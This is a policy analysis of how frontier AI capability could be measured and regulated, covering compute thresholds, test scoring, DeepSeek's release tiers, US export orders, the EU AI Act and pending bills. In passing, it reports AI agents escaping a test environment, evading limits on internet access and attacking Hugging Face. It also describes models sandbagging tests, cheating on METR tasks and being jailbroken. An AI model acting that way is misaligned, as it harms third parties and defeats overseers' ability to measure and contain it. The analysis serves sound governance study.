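| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek also analyses the danger further, reduces it, and gets approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The committee approves, and written evidence shows that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

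Before DeepSeek publishes a model, it will test it without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not come with the download, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It may then decide to sell access to the model through its website but withhold the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has not withdrawn any particular model or given up open weights.

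DeepSeek's reasoning partly resembles the argument that harm depends on context. Liu (刘, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company thinks risk depends on a model's tendencies, available resources and setting, as well as its capabilities. A model that can deceive people differs from one that is also inclined to. The agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face show why this distinction matters, but it is less reassuring for open-weight models, because users can download and retrain them.

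The tiers measure marginal risk by comparing each model with what people can already download. That makes sense for a single decision, but the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. A DeepSeek model slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight rival would be in L2. If Alibaba then published a stronger one, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, although it would be just as dangerous as before. Several developers could each publish a model only a little stronger than the last, and together make attackers much more capable. The strictest tier may also rarely apply while DeepSeek remains several months behind the frontier.

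The policy is also voluntary. Most of the committee's members will come from DeepSeek's teams, and Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. It also cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them. Unless DeepSeek publishes such results more often than that, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it has put a model in the right tier.

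Even so, DeepSeek's policy could lengthen the open-weight lag in the most dangerous areas, especially if other Chinese developers adopt something similar. Alibaba and Tencent had already released models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Actualno. A government could turn DeepSeek's conditions into a law on publishing weights by setting fixed red lines and having outsiders run the tests. Developers could still train the same models and use them internally, so preventing another attack like the one on Hugging Face would require separate rules on containment.

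## Whether capability can be measured well enough to regulate

A law that limits what AI models can do needs a measurement that determines when it applies. The main candidates are training compute, test results, and how a model compares with the best existing models. Lawmakers have no agreed definition of the "frontier" to use. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) lists definitions based on danger, compute, and ability relative to other models, and notes that some critics dismiss the term as hype.

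| Trigger | Example | When officials can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Before training, from the developer's plans | Measures the work that goes into a model rather than what it can do |
| Test results | Success in a simulated cyberattack | Once there is at least a partly trained model | Depends on how testers run the test |
| Relative position | Within 12 months of the best models | After tests of the model and its rivals | Moves whenever a rival improves |

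### Training compute as a first filter

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models to the government if their training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Neither rule bans models above its threshold. In the EU, the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. The developer can avoid these duties by showing that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

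The standard case for such thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Its main practical point is that a developer can estimate compute before training, from the model's design and the amount of data. A common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The compute needed to train a model, measured in FLOP, is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A developer that plans to train 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens can therefore expect to use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The owner of the data centre can check the figure from the number of chips used and how long they run, without seeing the model. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 such chips ten weeks.

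Nobody can calculate a model's abilities from its training compute. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect links in which compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts its abilities, which predict the harm it could do. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity skips the first link, because perplexity measures text prediction directly. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute only to select which models officials examine, and then using tests to determine what the developer has to do.

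*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made the main early objection. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold, and that no government has justified the number it chose. Hooker cites Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of its parameters. She headed the research arm of Cohere, which presented a version of her argument to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. As an AI developer, Cohere had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check her examples.

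Objections to compute thresholds based on parameter counts are weaker than they look, because training compute also depends on the amount of data. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data takes just as much compute to train. Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer using today's methods cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, so a threshold is hard to evade deliberately. Supporters and critics of thresholds agree that methods improve and that compute is a crude measure of risk, but disagree about whether it is good enough for a first filter.

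### What has changed since 2024

Better methods have probably weakened any fixed threshold. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that improved algorithms double the effect of a given amount of compute about every eight months. If that rate held after the EU law entered into force in August 2024, the compute needed two years later to match a model that had taken 10^25 FLOP would be:

10^25 ÷ 2^(24/8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

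Such a model would be well below the EU's threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but it is not obvious whether it should raise or lower it. Lowering it would keep up with gains in capability but cover more small developers. Even the current threshold will cover many more models as computing gets cheaper. In 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of only a handful of models above 10^25 FLOP, while the median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26.

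Compute has also become a worse guide to which model is strongest. When GPT-4 was a leading model, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* judges that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

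A training-compute threshold set between the levels used for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered only GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the stronger model. The EU's threshold probably covers both, since researchers estimate that GPT-4 had already crossed it. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. A law could count experiments too, but a company's experiments may contribute to several models, so officials would need a rule for dividing the compute among them.

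Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run. Later training typically used about 1% as much, although improvements made after the main run could raise ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The EU's law suggests counting all training before deployment. This count is more complete, but the total would rise little if a small amount of post-training produced a large gain in ability.

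Users can also make a model more capable by using more compute each time they run it, for instance to let it reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training compute threshold as capable as models above it. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that the two kinds of compute are interchangeable, so that a model trained with half as much compute performs equally well if its user runs it with twice as much. This substitution has limits, because a model eventually stops benefiting from extra time. If a threshold also counted the compute used to run the model, whether a model crossed it would depend on what each user did, and officials could no longer calculate this before training.

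Distillation creates another gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it lets developers get comparable abilities with much less compute, perhaps without reaching the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse measure only gradually, which seems too optimistic after GPT-5. Their filter can still be useful if the threshold is low and officials can also examine models below it, as EU law allows.

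### How test results depend on method

Tests measure ability more directly, but the result depends on how testers set them up. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

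A law that applied to models scoring 80% or more would have covered Astra with one set of software but not with the other. The standard software is fairer for ranking models because it gives them all the same help. The higher score better measures what Astra can do when someone tries hard, which is what a capability rule is supposed to control.

METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

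There is a case for either scoring method. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have shown that it can get round restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. METR did not consider the figures robust. Since the higher figure is about 24 times the lower, whether a model exceeded a legal limit set between them would depend on the scoring method. Legislation that limits the growth of capability, such as the SAFE AI Act, requires officials to compare the scores of successive models, so the same difficulty affects both scores in each comparison.

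A legislature could fix the test and scoring method in advance, so that developers can tell whether the law applies to them. But a developer could then train its model to do badly on that test while keeping the underlying skill. Officials can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them often, though developers would then have more trouble predicting whether the law covered them.

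### Abilities that tests miss

Under-elicitation means failing to bring out an ability that a model has. Testers may give poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software, and AISLE's small-model test showed how much can depend on the material a model receives. They may also stop too soon. If a model can carry out an attack in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see nothing. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

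1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

This makes it expensive to show that a model lacks an ability. Britain's AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at its simulated network attack. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the institute would need about 300 straight failures. At the full 100 million tokens per attempt, those 300 attempts would cost $750,000 at Mythos Preview's original price for input tokens alone.

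Even a thorough test covers only the methods of instructing or retraining a model that are known at the time. Someone may later find a better one, which is a particular concern for models with open weights.

A model may also recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The worked example on companies' warnings used a test that caught 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. If officials gave it to 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, 76 would pass, of which four (about 5%) would be dangerous. If dangerous models recognised the test half the time and hid their ability whenever they did, the test would catch only 40% of them, and 12 of the 84 models that passed (14%) would be dangerous. Because more models passed, officials might conclude that AI was getting safer.

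Heim and Koessler want testers to give models extra training before measuring them, to bring out as much ability as possible. This may also expose some deliberate underperformance, but it requires much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that outside assessors negotiate that access with developers and may soften their criticism to keep it. They propose four levels of audit, the highest of which could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two are not yet feasible. The specialised organisations that test frontier models probably employ only a few hundred people full-time, so there could soon be too few testers if a law required deep tests of every covered model.

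*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises a more basic problem: testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. It therefore prefers compute as the main trigger for a pause in training. A compute threshold can catch a model with an unforeseen ability, but only because it catches every large model, including harmless ones.

### Position relative to the best models

A relative definition removes the need to choose a fixed score. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. They chose ability over compute because ability is more closely related to risk. EU law also has a relative standard, since its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for identifying models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

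Such a definition stays current as models improve, but officials must know which model is best, and a company may be keeping that model private. If unreleased models such as Anthropic's count, a rival cannot tell whether its own model is within a year of the best. The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem by comparing each model only with those widely deployed for at least 12 months. Mythos Preview was never widely deployed, so under that definition it would not raise the threshold for other models.

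Brundage and colleagues acknowledge other faults in the definition. A model trained on specialized data could be dangerous in one field and still do poorly on general benchmarks. They also expect that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems within the definition. But a slowdown could also bring more systems within it, since competitors could catch up with the leaders more easily.

A greater difficulty for a capability rule is that a model leaves the frontier without becoming less capable. Mythos Preview will write exploits just as well when it is two years behind the best models. A twelve-month limit makes more sense as a rough guide to marginal risk. Open-weight models trail the best models by less than a year, so an older model would add little to what people could already download. But a law that relied only on this limit would stop imposing duties just as dangerous abilities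 became common, a weakness DeepSeek's tiers share.

Hooker instead proposes a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released that year, combined with an index of several measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would cover the same share of models whether all of that year's models were harmless or most were dangerous.

### Safety margins

Supporters of capability rules can reply that regulators in other fields also act on imperfect measurements and leave a margin for error. To set a limit for a chemical in food, regulators often take the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals and divide it by 100. Others use a rough measure to decide what to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before carrying out a full ecological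 risk assessment. Similarly, EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

Heim and Koessler suggest setting compute thresholds lower by about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. If officials believed that danger began with models trained on 10^26 FLOP, they would set the threshold at 10^25. But if improvements in algorithms alone double the effect of compute every eight months, they would use up that margin in about 27 months, so officials would have to keep revising the threshold.

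Test scores may need much wider margins. If a legislature wanted to cover every model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more, and scores could be too low by a factor of 24 (the range in METR's estimates), it would have to set the limit at one hour. That limit would cover many models already on general sale.

A safety margin works best when people know roughly how large their errors are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contrasts AI with aviation, where past accidents and known kinds of failure let people quantify the risk. AI has little such history, and new methods keep changing the size of the error. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a chemical.

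The comparison with other fields is more persuasive when the law demands something cheap. Suppose that a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and that stronger security or a halt to training would each prevent it. Needless security costs 1 unit and a needless halt costs 500. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, a measure is worth imposing when:

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × cost of the measure

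Security is then worth requiring if p is above about 0.1%, but a halt is worth requiring only if p is above 33%. High compute could plausibly justify believing that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous, but hardly a one-in-three chance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that compute is too poor a measure of risk to use in deciding whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

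This is a serious problem for bans on training. Compute is the only one of the three triggers that officials can calculate before training starts, and it is too crude to justify a ban by itself. Tests could provide better grounds, but only once developers have built at least part of the model.

### Whether deployment rules avoid the problem

Many deployment rules need the same measurements. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access, from models that anyone may download to frontier systems reserved for vetted organisations. To place a model in a tier, a regulator would consider its compute, its benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, which Toh and Jain list in order of increasing accuracy and cost. A model that hid its abilities could end up in too low a tier and reach too many people.

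A release rule, unlike a limit on training, may also require measuring how well a model's safeguards work. If the weights are open, users can weaken those safeguards after release. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. A good result for the original model is therefore weak evidence about altered copies, and a regulator would have to test the model without its safeguards, as DeepSeek plans to do.

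Even so, a mistake about a model on the developer's own servers is easier to correct. The model already exists, so officials do not have to forecast its abilities. The developer can start with a few customers, watch what they do and withdraw the model if necessary. Belfield suggests that when tests do not show a model to be acceptably safe, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing its release. Officials who wrongly forbid a training run may never find out, because nobody will see what the model could have done. They also cannot undo a mistaken approval once a model's weights have been openly released.

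Rules on use depend least on measuring capability. A prosecutor has to prove what someone did with a model, which seldom requires a benchmark score. Anthropic's vetting of security professionals likewise depends partly on facts about the user, though the company still has to test its models to know which ones require vetting.

A capability rule could gain some of the same advantages by dividing training into stages. The developer would train up to a set amount of compute, have the unfinished model tested, and continue only if it passed. If each stage doubled the total compute, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would take four stages. Officials would then have to predict only the effect of the next doubling, and they would have a real model to study. Ravindran and colleagues see a stronger case for testing at each increase in scale if abilities can appear abruptly. But an abrupt gain could still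 come between two tests. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that the tests themselves need secure containment.

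## What governments have done since April 2026, and what their rules control

Governments began restricting frontier models in 2026 without agreeing on how to measure them. The sharpest change came in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration had focused on winning an AI race with China and removing what it saw as obstacles, including regulation. But within ten weeks of the Mythos announcement, a Commerce Department order had taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

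### The American orders of June 2026

In May, Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, called for the government to approve new models much as it approves drugs. His proposal had no legal force, and Frazier thinks only Congress can make testing compulsory. A drug company may not sell a medicine until regulators accept the evidence for it, so Hassett was asking for a rule on when models can be released. But drug regulators also control trials on people before approval, and an equivalent for AI would cover a company's internal tests of hacking ability. No binding federal rule adopted since Hassett's proposal covers those tests.

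Trump chose a voluntary approach. His advisers were reportedly still renegotiating an executive order in late May (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*), and he issued it on 2 June. The order set up a classified process for benchmarking models (Rinehart 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself oblige a company to hand over a model, so the tests depended on developers' cooperation. Because the benchmarks are secret, the public cannot see which abilities worried the government or how it meant to measure them.

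Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale a week later. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Because export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, the order covered foreign nationals living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

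The stated reason was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got the model to identify software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. An American official confirmed that the order existed. Most of what the public learned about the evidence therefore came from Anthropic, the company under the order.

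The order fitted this reason poorly. An American can use a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, as easily as a foreigner can. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose vetted customers already had the model with some of those safeguards lifted. Officials may have had other, secret evidence. They may also have used export law because it let them act within days, even though it controls who receives a technology and the problem was what the technology would do for anyone.

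Unlike most release rules, the order also limited internal deployment, because it counted foreign employees as recipients. Anthropic's American staff could still use both models, and Greenberg Traurig's description of the order includes nothing that would have stopped them from training a stronger one.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". By including future models, the agreement goes well beyond the order, which concerned only two products. Anthropic made only vague statements about what had changed technically, according to Rinehart, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the weakness or the government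 decided to tolerate it.

### Licensing without a licence

Rinehart, who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime". Nobody declared an emergency, and companies may still release models in principle. But he argues that their freedom to do so increasingly depends on standards that officials devise in secret and enforce at their discretion, and that companies are less and less able to contest the government's judgement.

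The government says in its defence that it obtained better security. Lutnick described the outcome as a set of commitments by Anthropic, and the suspension was short. The government also has a good reason to keep the content of a hacking test secret, since developers could train a model to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. But that reason doesn't apply to the procedure. A university can publish an exam's pass mark and the rules for appeals without revealing the questions.

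Rinehart's description is largely accurate. The June restrictions also kept OpenAI from releasing its latest model, so they were not just a dispute with one company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who want far more regulation than Rinehart does, see the same thing. They write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. However, Rinehart's complaints about secrecy and discretion are a stronger argument against this way of regulating than against regulation itself, since a statute could make the criteria public.

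Officials spent the summer on a more permanent procedure. In late July they were close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before public release, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. It was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could refuse in practice. CBS News reported in August that the framework was still secret. Secrecy makes a voluntary standard less useful because customers and rivals can't see what a company has agreed to do.

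### The White House accord

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that by September Trump had dismissed as a "hoax" the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He seems to have meant this as a reason to distrust the executives, but a warning is usually more credible when it could ruin the person giving it.

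Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its main measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, are voluntary, and it leaves room for regulation later, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff replies that moral authority isn't enough to overcome the profit motive, and that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors.

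On 3 December the SI Force, a White House body whose initials stand for "super intelligence", set the accord's first deadlines. It gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Four weeks may not be enough time to find a qualified auditor, since so few people do this work. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful and their behaviour becomes more difficult to explain. A hurried audit could easily miss a problem like the one at OpenAI in July. Still, an auditor with enough access could inspect internal tests, which neither the export order nor a review before public release was designed to do.

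The federal government limits what some foreign developers can build. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for some shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in countries including China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Developers need such chips to train frontier models, so the rule works as a rough capability limit abroad. Support for going further is unusually broad. In January a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill giving Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. Fear of China explains this support better than fear of restricted models does, since the vote came before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos.

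### What the EU AI Act attaches to

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place such models on the EU market. Under Article 3, a company does this when it first supplies a model there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not it charges. A developer that gives even one German bank access to a restricted model as part of its business has supplied the model. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries may have brought Mythos Preview under the Act, if any of the new members were in the EU.

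The Act treats a model that never leaves the company differently. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, might extend the law to some internal use, but it would be a weak basis for stopping a model. It exempts a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model falls outside this exemption if it writes the code for a company's products, or if it breaks into another firm and takes personal data. But recitals only help courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

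Once a model is on the market, the Act's duties also cover how it was made. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from a model's development, and to report serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, these duties could have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part, if OpenAI sold it in the EU. They would not ordinarily have applied to the research model that carried out most of the attack. The European Commission's strongest powers are to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and these powers help little when nobody outside the company has the model.

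A company therefore takes on the Act's duties only by supplying a model to others, regardless of what the model can do. A developer could avoid those duties by keeping its best model to itself and using it to build products for sale.

### State laws

American states have gone further than Congress. SB 53, a California law from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). California recently added a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems and a register of AI auditors. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for much stronger powers (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*). Companies would need independent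 testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The cap would be a capability rule, but it is only a recommendation so far.

### Three broad bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three broad proposals on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a revised outline of her FRONTIER Act in November. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill with her, has not formally joined the new version. On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

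Hashim and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Transformer and welcome all three bills, say each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and each would allow the government to block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a big change from the original FRONTIER Act in July, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports.

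FRONTIER applies earliest of the bills. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Saxena describes the bill's duties as depending on what a system can do, but the bill defines which companies it covers by training compute.

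A company that crosses the threshold would have to publish information about its models and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the July version, explains that a company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly independent audit. The analysis calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though the commerce secretary could use an emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards, so FRONTIER covers training but would require little of most developers unless there is an emergency.

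MONITOR would apply later and require more. It would create a full licensing system in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That would put the administration's informal practice into law and make it possible to publish the standards Rinehart says are missing. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, however, a developer that never sought to release a model would not need approval.

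SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. FRONTIER and MONITOR leave testing to independent organisations. Government testers rely on Congress for funding rather than on fees from developers, but Winter and Bullock already consider the budget of CAISI, the federal testing body, far too small.

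SAFE also contains the clearest capability rule in the three bills. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building frontier models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would let the agency set the numerical limits, which makes them easier to revise but leaves the most contested decision to officials. Those officials would also face the scoring problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

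The sponsors have said less in public about this power than about safety checks. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", which supports a rule on release. Jacobs wrote that Americans were "rightly concerned about unchecked AI", but she also pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Those incidents support SAFE's rules on internal deployment better than public concern does, because the harm occurred before release. Neither argument is specifically about how fast capability should grow.

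### A ban on superintelligence

The ban that Sanders and Casar announced in September would be the strictest capability rule, because it would forbid companies from developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or can dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

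The first part of this definition is broader than Casar's slogan, because it would cover even a system that people controlled perfectly. It is also hard to apply, because a court would need to know how many human abilities a system must match, and whether it must match an average person or the best in each field. If matching people on some tasks were enough, the ban might cover models already on sale, but if a system had to match them on every task, a single weakness could exempt a very dangerous one.

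### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. When Lieu and Moran announced the bill on 23 July, they cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed to wording in the bill that might exclude that breach.

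The dates help explain this. The draft is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026), so it probably wasn't written with the breach in mind.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) supports Broadband Breakfast's doubt. The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers "such technology" to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. OpenAI did not offer the research model to anyone. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model launched in 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025. If a court applied the revenue threshold to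 each model separately, the bill would exempt every new model until at least the January after its launch. If the court read "technology" to mean OpenAI's whole line of models, the company would easily meet the threshold.

Even if the bill covered OpenAI, it might not cover the breach. A "covered incident" must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that it ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a structured test.

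Without that exclusion, the breach would probably count, because the bill covers a system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they got around their limits on internet access and messages. The breach would not qualify on the size of the harm, since it killed nobody and did far less than $100 million of damage.

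Officials could fix only part of the problem. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies within 90 days of the bill's passage and every year after that, so it could extend the law to unreleased models. Roll Call reports that the department's cybersecurity agency would also decide which incidents count, but the provision on updating definitions does not mention incidents. Congress would probably have to change the testing exclusion. Some exclusion is sensible, because testers try to provoke models into hiding their actions or resisting shutdown, and the department does not need a report every time they succeed. If the exclusion applied only while a model stayed inside its test environment, those tests would still be exempt, but the law would have covered the breach.

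The bill addresses some of Rinehart's objections to the June order. The department would have to report to Congress why it had issued an emergency order. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, with a decision due five days later, and could take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. In the meantime, it would have to obey the order or face fines of up to $20 million a day. None of this would prevent a developer from training a more powerful model, since a kill switch controls only existing systems.

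### One case under every rule

Suppose an American developer has trained a frontier model it does not intend to release. During an internal test of hacking ability, the model breaks into an outside company and copies some data, but hurts nobody. The table lists how each rule would apply to the model. The last five rows cover proposals.

| Rule | Would it apply? | When it takes hold | Who may stop the model |
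|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | Only indirectly, because they restrict who has access | When officials issue an order | The Commerce Department can cut off foreign staff, but American staff could continue |
| Testing framework and White House accord | Only as far as the developer has agreed | Before release, or during an audit | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Generally no, while the model is off the market | When the developer supplies the model in the EU | Nobody at this stage; the Commission after that |
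| California's SB 53 | Partly, through the developer's duty to publish how it manages internal risks | During internal use | Nobody can order a halt under this law |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably | Before internal deployment, or in an emergency | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Its approval requirement would not | Before release | The regulator, if the developer later seeks a release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, if training passed 10^26 operations | From the start of training | The commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
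| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because the model is unreleased and under test | After a covered incident | The Department of Homeland Security, if the incident counts |
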